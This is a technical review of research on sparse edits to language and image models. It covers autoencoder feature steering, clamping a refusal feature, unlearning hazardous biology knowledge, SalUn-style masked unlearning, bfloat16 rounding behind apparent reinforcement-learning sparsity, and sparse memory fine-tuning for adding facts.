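- **JumpReLU** autoencoders set a strength to zero below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged above. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, give the loss as ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀.
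- **TopK** autoencoders keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. The count is a fixed budget, so the main loss is just ‖h − ĥ‖².

In the example above, a JumpReLU or TopK autoencoder that keeps the feature can represent it at its full strength of 5. According to work cited in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), JumpReLU gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the standard design.

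The remaining error can still be large. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested publicly released autoencoders on two small Google models. The one for Gemma 2 2B left 27% of the variance in the activations unexplained with about 89 features active, while the one for Gemma 3 1B left 1% with about 11 active. A low percentage doesn't always mean the reconstruction is good, because a few very large coordinates can account for most of the variance.

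### One feature changes thousands of coordinates

The L0 count in these losses is the number of features active on an input, which differs from the number an edit changes. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The autoencoder has 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time, and their main edit changed one feature.

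If an edit changes feature j from fⱼ to fⱼ′, the decoder equation gives the change in the activation as

(fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ.

Raising feature j from 0 to 12 adds 12vⱼ to Phi-3 Mini's residual stream, which has 3,072 coordinates. This edit has an L0 count of 1 in features, but because vⱼ is usually dense, the count in coordinates can be as high as 3,072. Its L1 norm is 12 in features and, if vⱼ has length 1, at most 12 × √3,072 ≈ 665 in coordinates.

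The number of features an edit changes also depends on which autoencoder the editor uses. Borobia and colleagues trained several on the same model with different random starting values, and fewer than 4% of the features in one had a close match in another. Their autoencoders were trained on only 1.5 million tokens, so better-trained ones may agree more. Still, an edit that changes one feature in one autoencoder may require changing several in another.

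Duan tested how much side effects vary when the count stays at one. He took 300 features in each of four models and added each feature's direction to the activation at a strength of 1. To first order, this changes a later feature by

strength × (gradient of the later feature · direction added),

so a direction that overlaps with what many later features respond to will disturb many of them. Duan measured this disturbance relative to the edit's effect on the output, and also how consistent that effect was from one text to the next.

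He could partly predict both measures before editing, from statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours. In GPT-2 Small, features that he predicted would be clean had more consistent effects on new text and disturbed other features less. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the disturbance was lower, and in Pythia-70M, only the consistency was clearly better. All the edits had the same sparsity and strength, so the choice of feature must matter too. However, most of the edits that follow are far stronger than these, which had a strength of 1, and disturbing another feature doesn't necessarily damage an ability.

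### Damage from the reconstruction itself

An editor who changes a feature and passes the decoder's output to the next layer makes a larger edit than intended. The new activation is

ĥ + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ = h − ε + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ,

so the edit also removes ε on every input, even if no feature changes. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) measured this cost for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction raised the loss on web text by 0.886, which makes perplexity about 2.4 times higher.

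Adding ε back solves this. The edited activation is then h + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ, which equals h when the feature's strength doesn't change. O'Brien and colleagues do this. Duan adds a direction straight to the activation, which has the same result.

Leaving ε out can also distort experiments on which features matter. Borobia and colleagues zeroed one feature at a time, passed the reconstruction to the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence from the original output. They found that features that survive pruning are no more important to the output than features that don't. But as described, every KL value includes the effect of removing ε, which could easily hide differences between features. Comparing each result with the output from a reconstruction with no feature zeroed would fix this.

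The same problem affects Neural FOXP2, a method by Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. It combines several restrictions on an edit. It selects a small set of features, finds a few main directions in which they differ between English and the new language, and pushes along those directions in a limited range of layers. It also aims to limit drift in the rest of the model's behaviour.

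Saha and colleagues select features by pushing each one slightly and dividing the resulting rise in target-language probability by the size of the push. Their formula measures this rise from the unedited model rather than from the reconstruction without a push. With a push of 0.1, a 0.02 rise from the reconstruction alone would add 0.2 to the score of every feature in that layer, including features with no effect on language. The selected features may therefore merely be more active on Hindi or Spanish text. The researchers report better performance on Hindi and Spanish tasks, but this measures efficacy and is not evidence that the restrictions protected English.

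### Amplifying a refusal feature at every token

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse more unsafe requests. They recorded which features were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested those features on other prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. They *clamped* this feature, meaning they fixed its strength at 10 or 12 whatever the input. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. In the table, WildGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

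| Measure | Original | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
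| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model's extra refusals of safe prompts were predictable, unlike its collapse in mathematics and general knowledge. Neither refusals nor reconstruction error explains the collapse, because the researchers found no refusals in the model's benchmark answers and added the reconstruction error back. On MMLU, the model chose answer C far more often than any other, which may account for some of the drop on that benchmark. But accuracy also fell by 47 points on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

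The damage grew much faster than the edit. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 makes the edit about 20% larger if the feature is normally inactive, so the second-order estimate from earlier would predict about 44% more damage. Instead, the drop in MMLU accuracy more than tripled, from 10 points to 33. Accuracy isn't the same as loss, but this suggests the edit was too large for small-edit estimates to be useful.

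Amplifying a feature for philosophy could lower benchmark accuracy even more, so the problem isn't specific to safety. A similar refusal edit in Llama-3.1-8B cut MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. These results are strong evidence that changing only one feature doesn't make an edit safe. The autoencoder was fairly small, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger one with narrower features might allow more precise steering.

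### Clamping features only where they are active

An edit can also be sparse over inputs, changing a feature only when the feature is already active. The refusal feature, by contrast, was clamped at every token of every prompt. Farrell and colleagues used edits of this sparse kind to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested only those of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 multiple-choice questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

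The first example was a feature active on text about evolution and adaptation, with a maximum strength of about 11. On one question about bacteria in bats, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99 when the feature was set to zero. Setting it to −20 made the model equally confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall at any setting down to −30.

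Removing the feature's contribution was therefore not enough. When the feature is at its maximum strength, clamping it to −20 changes its activation by about 31, nearly three times as much as ablation does. The model also switched confidently to one wrong answer, whereas a model that had forgotten the fact would be expected to guess.

For broader unlearning in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers selected features that were common in hazardous biology papers and active on at most about 1% of ordinary tokens. Clamping 10 of them added less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50, although the number clamped did not clearly affect MMLU scores.

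They compared these edits with *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU), which fine-tunes weights in three layers to disrupt activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. At similar levels of unlearning, the feature edits hurt performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether it matters which feature is clamped, or only when. Whenever a selected feature was active, they clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the target knowledge and increased loss more, so the choice of feature mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random features worked about as well as the selected ones. The selected features in that model may have served mainly to detect biology questions, and any large change to the activations may have been enough to disrupt the answer.

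The target measure also has a weakness. The older model could answer 39 of its 172 questions correctly, in every order of the answer choices, without seeing the question. An edit could lower the score on these 39 by disrupting the model's guessing, without removing any knowledge of biology.

### Deciding once for each text

Acting only on tokens where a feature is active still affects a lot of ordinary text. If a feature were active on 1% of tokens at random, a 500-token text would have a 99% chance of containing at least one clamp. Real activations come in clusters, so the true figure is lower, but it rises again with ten or twenty features. Muhamed and colleagues therefore make one decision for each text. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, has four steps:

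1. For each feature, divide its mean squared strength on hazardous text by the same figure for ordinary text. Keep the features with the highest ratios, and from those take the 10 to 20 that are strongest on hazardous text.
2. For any new text, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active.
3. Set a threshold that only about 5% of ordinary texts exceed.
4. If a text exceeds it, clamp all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

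The edit changes fewer texts than Farrell and colleagues' edit does, but it changes more tokens within a flagged text because it clamps features even where they weren't active. Acting less often can lower the average damage, but it doesn't protect an ordinary text that the edit flags by mistake.

Muhamed and colleagues justify the ratio in step 1 with a simple model in which zeroing a feature changes the output in proportion to the square of the feature's strength. The output's sensitivity to the feature then cancels out of the ratio. But the method clamps features to values as low as −500, and under the same model, clamping a feature of strength f to −c changes the output in proportion to (f + c)². When c = 500, this is 250,000 for an inactive feature and 260,100 for one with a strength of 10. The clamp is therefore nearly as disruptive on ordinary text as on hazardous text, so most of the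 protection for ordinary text has to come from the decision about when to apply it.

The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. Both accuracy columns include only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order, so that model scores 100% on each.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
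| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The MMLU scores are close together because the researchers chose the settings that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. The MT-Bench differences may be noise, because the scores had a variance of 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4) across five runs.

A separate experiment compares conditional and unconditional clamping more directly, using the same method to choose features for both. Unconditional clamps stronger than −100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. When the method decided for each text whether to clamp, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and the unlearning was as good or better. This is good evidence that restricting when an edit acts can protect other abilities, at least when off-target inputs are easy to tell apart from the target.

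The MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which are easy to tell apart from the dangerous knowledge the edit targets. They did not cover biology, where mistaken clamps are most likely. In one version of the method, the researchers chose features by searching for descriptions that matched "Biology". The MMLU test can't show whether such an edit removes only dangerous knowledge or biology in general.

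Their experiments on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, are more demanding. In one, the model had to forget certain BBC news articles and remember others from the same source. Its score for knowledge of the target articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the others fell from 26.8 to 25.7. In the other, it had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it knew from a fan encyclopaedia about them. Its score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and its score on the encyclopaedia rose slightly. Scores for reciting the target texts word for word fell less, by about 44% in both experiments.

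### Training the suppression into the weights

All these edits act while the model runs, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave them out. CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, changes the weights instead. It selects features that are more active on hazardous text than on related harmless text, then trains a low-rank adapter to make them less active on the hazardous text. Two other loss terms keep activations close to the original model's, one on the harmless text and the other on 20 sentences about nearby topics. Although CRISP targets a sparse set of features, its weight changes are dense.

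The researchers tried 200 settings for each method and used separate questions for the final test. Ordinary biology here means school and college biology questions. An AI judge rated fluency from 0 to 2 on biology prompts, including some on topics close to the target, such as infection.

| Model | Edit | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
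| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to near the 25% expected from guessing, and it preserved ordinary biology knowledge much better than RMU did. Its main drawback was a loss of fluency. In Llama, fluency fell by 38%, even though MMLU accuracy dropped by less than a point.

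CRISP's advantage was smaller for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. In Llama, CRISP lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.3 points while RMU left it unchanged, although CRISP also removed more of the target knowledge. After CRISP, accuracy on ordinary computing questions fell by one point in each model. Those scores are all whole numbers, as they would be on a 100-question test, so each drop may be a single question.

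Some of the selected features were less specific than their labels suggested, and more related to hazardous subjects. In Gemma, a feature with a label about flowers was also active on text about viral replication, and one with a label about financial crises was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing either feature could affect both its labeled subject and the hazardous one, though the preservation terms favor an adapter that suppresses it only on hazardous text.

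CRISP's better results can't be credited to feature sparsity alone. Like CRISP, RMU tries to preserve activations on harmless text, but it disrupts the whole activation on hazardous text and has no term for preserving nearby topics. Training an adapter to disrupt the whole activation while keeping CRISP's preservation terms would help show how much the choice of features contributed.

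## Evidence from sparse updates in unlearning, fine-tuning and fact editing

Training a model further while updating only some of its weights is a more direct way to get a sparse edit than CRISP's method. Researchers have used this to remove the influence of training data and to teach models new facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to change surprisingly few weights, though rounding explains much of that.

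### An L1 penalty on the model instead of the edit

The goal of *machine unlearning* is to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The benchmark is a model retrained from scratch without them. If the examples are random photographs, the retrained model will still classify most of them correctly, so the unlearned model should match its accuracy on them.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, proposed L1-sparse unlearning, which minimises

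L_retain(θ) + γ‖θ‖₁,

where L_retain is the loss on the remaining training data. The forgotten examples don't appear in this formula. The model is supposed to lose them as it trains on everything else and its weights shrink.

The penalty applies to the model's weights θ. In terms of the edit δ, it is γ‖θ₀ + δ‖₁, which is smallest when δ = −θ₀ and every weight is zero. Shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the penalty by 0.1γ, even if that weight has nothing to do with the forgotten data. Like pruning, the method therefore tends to produce a sparse model through a dense edit.

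Jia and colleagues' experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they removed a random 10% of the training images with a constant penalty, the model's test accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 94.4% after retraining. Reducing the penalty during training raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 91.3%.

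Pruning 95% of the weights before unlearning made forgetting easier. Fine-tuning on nine classes left accuracy on the tenth at 77% in the dense model and 26% in the pruned one. Pruning didn't help preservation. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the remaining training images was 99.9% in both models. After gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forgotten images, it was 92.6% in the dense model and 87.7% in the pruned one.

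### Choosing weights by gradient

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, put the sparsity in the edit. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forgotten examples in the original model.
2. Let a weight move only if the absolute value of its gradient is above a threshold, by default the median. Freeze the rest.
3. Train the unfrozen weights to give random wrong labels to the forgotten examples and correct labels to the others.

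The default threshold allows half of the weights to change, which is a very loose L0 constraint. B-TAP's edits changed about one weight in 100,000.

Fan and colleagues also tested the same random-label training without a mask, both with and without an L1 penalty on the parameter change, β‖θ − θ₀‖₁. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Data removed | Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images |
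|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | Retraining | 0.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| | L1-sparse | 0.0 | 97.9 | 92.3 |
| | Random labels, no mask | 10.7 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| | SalUn | 0.1 | 99.9 | 94.6 |
| | L1 penalty on the change | 2.9 | 99.9 | 94.6 |
| Random 10% | Retraining | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| | L1-sparse | 95.8 | 97.7 | 91.6 |
| | Random labels, no mask | 92.4 | 99.7 | 92.8 |
| | SalUn | 97.2 | 99.6 | 93.9 |
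| | L1 penalty on the change | 95.8 | 99.7 | 93.4 |
| Random 50% | Retraining | 92.1 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| | L1-sparse | 98.6 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| | Random labels, no mask | 95.2 | 99.6 | 91.3 |
| | SalUn | 92.3 | 94.3 | 89.3 |
| | L1 penalty on the change | 96.6 | 99.6 | 91.8 |

The mask did not consistently preserve accuracy. Compared with unmasked training, it made no difference to accuracy on the retained images when a class was removed. It raised test accuracy by about one percentage point when 10% of the images were removed, but lowered accuracy on the retained images by five points when half were removed. Fan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so the edits also differed in strength.

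The SalUn paper ranks methods by their average gap from retraining across four measures, and SalUn has the smallest gap in both random-removal tasks. In the 10% task, the mask cut that gap from 7.15 to 1.15 points. Nearly all of the improvement was on a privacy test of whether the forgotten images can be identified as training data. In the same task, adding the mask to two other unlearning methods lowered each method's accuracy on retained images by about four points.

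When half the images had to be forgotten, the L1 penalty on the change preserved far more accuracy than SalUn, but it left accuracy on the forgotten images 4.5 points above the retrained model's. Shrinkage may explain this pattern, since a weaker edit does less damage. Fan and colleagues suspect that the L1 version did worse overall because it doesn't strictly enforce sparsity. They got their best results by reducing the penalty during training, which could allow many small changes to return.

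SalUn's strongest evidence for choosing weights by gradient comes from making an image generator forget aeroplanes. Updating a random set of weights gave noisy images for "airplane" and worse images of other things, while updating the weights SalUn chose kept the other images clear. Updating 90% of the weights removed aeroplanes but lowered image quality, and updating only 10% didn't remove aeroplanes.

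### The 2026 test of saliency

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. They started from the same trained ResNet-18 each time and varied only the mask, keeping the random-label loss, learning rate and data fixed. They removed each of ten classes in turn, with three random seeds.

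Every version reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, whether it used SalUn's mask, a random mask or no mask. The researchers then looked for traces of the class inside the model with a *prototype recovery* test. They averaged the activations from five images of the forgotten class and checked whether new images of that class fell closer to this average than to the averages for other classes.

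| Weights allowed to move | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half, chosen by SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Half, chosen at random | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Half, chosen by average squared gradient | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| All | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Early layers only (25%) | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the first four versions hid the class from the output but left it almost fully recoverable. The differences were significantly smaller than the 5-point margin that Habbati and colleagues had set in advance, as Singh recommends. On CIFAR-100, the comparisons with random and unmasked training were too noisy to be conclusive. In a second test, which trained a simple classifier on the activations, the results for SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask differed by at most 0.6 points on either dataset.

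SalUn's masks also depended little on the class they were meant to remove. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between masks for two different classes (shared weights divided by all weights in either mask) was 0.397. The overlap between a class's mask and one computed from the retained images was 0.395, and the overlap expected by chance was 0.333.

Habbati and colleagues explain the equivalence by *gradient concentration*. About 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 falls in the last two blocks of layers and the output layer, so any mask leaves most of the change there. This explanation is weaker than the experiment because those layers hold about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so an evenly spread gradient would put roughly the same share there. The gradient of the random-label loss, which drives the training, is more concentrated, with about 99% in those layers.

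In a follow-up, the researchers froze the last block and the output layer, and the model's accuracy on the class still fell to between 0% and 4%. Gradient concentration therefore isn't necessary for forgetting at the output. The location of the edit did affect what remained inside the model, since recovery on CIFAR-100 was more than twice as high when only early layers changed.

The study is good evidence that, for classes of small photographs, SalUn's mask doesn't remove the class more deeply than a random mask does. It mostly measured forgetting, so it doesn't establish whether SalUn's mask spares retained classes better. Habbati and colleagues accept that a mask may protect parts of a model from unnecessary updates. They didn't test image generators, where Fan and colleagues saw the clearest benefit, or language models.

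### Why reinforcement learning seems to make sparse edits

In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the high-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training, including training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, although nothing in it encouraged sparsity. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

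Some researchers suggest that sparse updates might explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. That would be important evidence for sparse edits, but the L0 count, which is the number of weights changed, depends on how the computer stores the weights.

The models used *bfloat16*, a number format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight w, the gap between one storable number and the next is

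2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7),

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number. For a weight of 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. A change of less than half that, or 0.00006, rounds back to the original value. Reinforcement learning often uses learning rates of around 0.000001 to 0.000003, and with common training methods a single step moves a weight by roughly that much. At 0.000003 per step, a weight of 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction before the stored value changed.

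Training software often keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up. The two copies can give different L0 counts. Suppose training moves each of a billion weights from 0.02 to 0.02005. The edit has an L0 count of a billion and an L1 norm of 50,000 in the precise copy, but both are zero in the bfloat16 copy.

Later papers support this explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, but most of the resulting changes disappear in rounding. It also found that learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so the rates that work for reinforcement learning also produce apparent sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise traces the sparsity to the conversion from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16. In a format with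 finer spacing, 2.4% of weights visibly changed between updates, compared with less than 1% in bfloat16.

The same rounding can also delay the effect of training. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that, in a test on logic puzzles, the copy of the model generating answers was effectively frozen for about the first 20 steps.

The measured difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also depends on how changed weights are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, that tolerance is wider than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, so they missed some real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test that adjusts for the size of each weight and still found a difference, with reinforcement learning leaving 36% to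 92% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning typically leaving 0.6% to 18.8%.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to training on text that the model already finds likely. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. This result is compatible with the rounding explanation, because familiar text may produce smaller or less consistent changes, which are more likely to be lost to rounding.

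They also trained a model again, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new model matched or beat the original on every test, and no weight differed between the two by more than 0.0001. This shows that the selected weights were enough, though freezing the others should make little difference if their changes would have rounded away anyway. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60% also changed in another, compared with 37% expected by chance. Rounding might also explain part of this overlap, because smaller changes survive rounding in small weights, so the same small weights would tend to change each time.

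Changes lost in rounding have no effect on the stored model, so these edits are sparse when developers publish the weights in bfloat16. But we can't conclude that sparsity preserves earlier abilities, because low learning rates and familiar text keep the changes small, and small changes would probably do less damage even if they all survived rounding.

### Teaching a model a thousand facts

Work on sparse memory fine-tuning provides better evidence because it limits which weights can change and compares different limits in the same model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.3-billion-weight language model in which a *memory layer* replaces one of the MLPs. The layer holds a million slots, each with a key and a list of 1,024 values. For each token, it finds the slots whose keys best match the current activation (32 for each of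 four memory heads) and adds their lists together, giving better matches more weight.

If training changes only the values in certain slots, the model's output stays exactly the same for any text that retrieves none of them. Editing an ordinary MLP weight doesn't guarantee this. But some slots help with grammar or general knowledge, so many texts retrieve them.

Lin and colleagues avoid those slots with a score borrowed from document search, called TF-IDF:

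score = (share of this batch's retrievals that go to the slot) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1)).

Here B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 in the experiments), and b is how many of them retrieve the slot. The logarithm is about 0.001 for a slot that 999 batches retrieve and about 4.6 for a slot that only nine retrieve, so the second slot scores over 4,000 times higher for the same number of retrievals. At each training step, only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots can change. The ordinary text acts as a preservation set, although the method uses it only to choose slots.

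In the main test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another, using batches of paraphrases of each fact. They then measured its F1 score, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with low-rank adapters, but by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well.

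Some of that gap may come from the training setup. The adapters and full fine-tuning used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, while the sparse method used plain gradient descent (SGD). Lin and colleagues say that the sparse method still forgot less when every method used AdamW, and they also give results for the other two with SGD:

| Method, trained with SGD | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions |
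|---|---|---|
| Lowest learning rates (almost no learning) | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Low-rank adapter, best learning | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning, similar learning | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, best learning | 0.65 | 0.01 |

With SGD, the adapter's score on NaturalQuestions fell by about 36%, half the headline figure, but the adapter learned less than the sparse method, which scored above 0.7 on the new facts. The NaturalQuestions scores were low from the start, so these percentage drops are fairly small in absolute terms.

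The comparisons within the memory model are more informative about sparsity because the architecture stays the same. Training every retrieved slot taught the facts about as well as training only the top 500, but caused more forgetting. Fine-tuning the whole memory model caused far more forgetting. The sparser edit therefore did less off-target damage for a similar effect on the target, which Prakash and colleagues mostly did not find with their masks.

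The choice of slots also mattered. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots only by how often the model retrieved them for the new facts, training the same number of slots led to similar learning but more forgetting. Using the TriviaQA questions instead of ordinary text as the comparison also led to more forgetting. So part of the benefit of training fewer slots must come from leaving out the ones that other texts use. An experiment that trained different numbers of slots, all equally rare in ordinary text, would separate this effect from that of the number of slots.

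Even if each edit changes only a small share of the memory, a series of edits can change much of it. Each fact can change 500 slots, or 512,000 values, which is about 0.05% of the memory. If every fact used different slots, 1,000 facts would change about half of it. Facts may need fewer slots than this, since training 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly in three examples that Lin and colleagues examined.

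In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLPs in an existing model of half a billion weights with memory layers, which they trained on general instructions before teaching the model any facts. Full fine-tuning then raised the loss on mathematics problems, while with sparse updates the model forgot little and learned the facts faster. As with circuit condensation, though, a fair test would also count whatever the model lost in the conversion. Scoring memory slots by KL divergence instead of TF-IDF caused slightly more forgetting on one set of facts but made training more stable on another.

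### Two L1 norms for successive edits

Many fact-editing methods change an ordinary MLP matrix instead of a memory layer. One common form adds a matrix uvᵀ for each fact, where v determines which activations trigger the edit and u determines what the edit adds to the output. Each edit is usually dense, and repeated edits add up in the same MLP matrix. A matrix norm can measure that growth, but "L1 norm" has two meanings for matrices.

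The one used so far is the entry-by-entry L1 norm. The *matrix* L1 norm adds up the absolute values within each column and takes the largest total. Consider two edits to a small matrix:

| Edit | First row | Second row | Entry-by-entry L1 | Matrix L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Q | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |

P is denser than Q, and it has the smaller matrix norm. The matrix norm is useful because it limits how far an edit Δ can move the matrix's output on any input x:

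‖Δx‖₁ ≤ (matrix L1 norm of Δ) · ‖x‖₁.

For the input (1, 0), P changes the output by (1, 1) and Q changes it by (2, 2), so both reach their limits.

The two norms can grow at very different rates over a long series of edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits adds 1 to the absolute total of a single column. If they all add to the same column, both norms reach 1,000. If each uses a different column, the entry-by-entry norm still reaches 1,000 but the matrix norm stays at 1. A large part of the model can therefore change while the matrix norm stays low. When a model loses other abilities as a norm rises, the cause could be either the norm or the number of edits, because the two rise together.

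In a memory layer, each slot's values act as one column. Each head gives its retrieved slots positive weights that add up to 1, so an edit can't change what the head reads by more than it changes the most heavily edited slot. Writing each new fact to fresh slots keeps that limit low however many facts the editor adds, while writing repeatedly to the same slots can raise it with every fact.

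## Whether sparsity is what protects the other abilities

Edits that change fewer weights also tend to be smaller overall and to move the model's outputs less, and the method that chose the weights has often avoided those that matter for other tasks. In Lin and colleagues' memory layer, for example, the protected slots were those the model uses most on ordinary text. When a sparse edit spares other abilities, the reason could therefore be its direction, rank, size or effect on the outputs rather than its sparsity. Dense edits that do little damage help to separate these explanations, as do edits that change the same number of weights with different results.

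### A dense edit along flat directions

CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues, sets no limit on how many weights can change within the layers it trains. It protects other abilities by using the curvature of the preservation loss. Suppose an edit to two weights raises that loss by

½(δ₁ + δ₂)²,

and the target requires δ₁ − δ₂ = 2. The edit (2, 0) raises the loss by 2, and so does (0, −2), but (1, −1) doesn't raise it at all. All three have an L1 norm of 2, and the only harmless one is the densest.

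In this example the loss is flat along (1, −1) and steep along (1, 1). CrispEdit looks for the steep directions in a real model and avoids them:

1. Estimate the curvature of the preservation loss, using samples of Wikipedia text.
2. List the directions from steepest to flattest, and forbid the steepest ones until they account for a set share of the total curvature (70% or 90% in the main tests).
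3. Train on the new facts, but remove the part of each gradient that lies along a forbidden direction.

Removing the (1, 1) part of (2, 0), for example, leaves (1, −1).

Curvature is enough to describe the damage only if the preservation loss has no slope, and developers rarely train large models until the slope reaches zero. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure preservation with a *Bregman divergence*, which subtracts the first-order part of the change in loss. For the usual language-model loss, this is exactly the KL divergence of the edited model's outputs from the original's. CrispEdit therefore limits how much an edit changes the model's outputs on the preservation text, to second order.

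The full curvature matrix is too large to compute. One MLP output matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. The K-FAC approximation replaces it with two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The curvature of any pairing of an input direction with an output direction is the product of two numbers, one from each matrix. CrispEdit rewrites the gradient in terms of these pairings, sets the high-curvature ones to zero and converts the result back. This is a 0/1 mask like those in sparse editing, but it applies to combinations of weights rather than individual ones, so the change to the weights is dense.

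Ikram and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts by training the MLP output matrices of five layers, about 294 million weights in total. The model wrote its own answers, and another model judged them. The table gives results for facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and the average score on five benchmarks that cover academic knowledge, instruction following, common misconceptions, science and mathematics.

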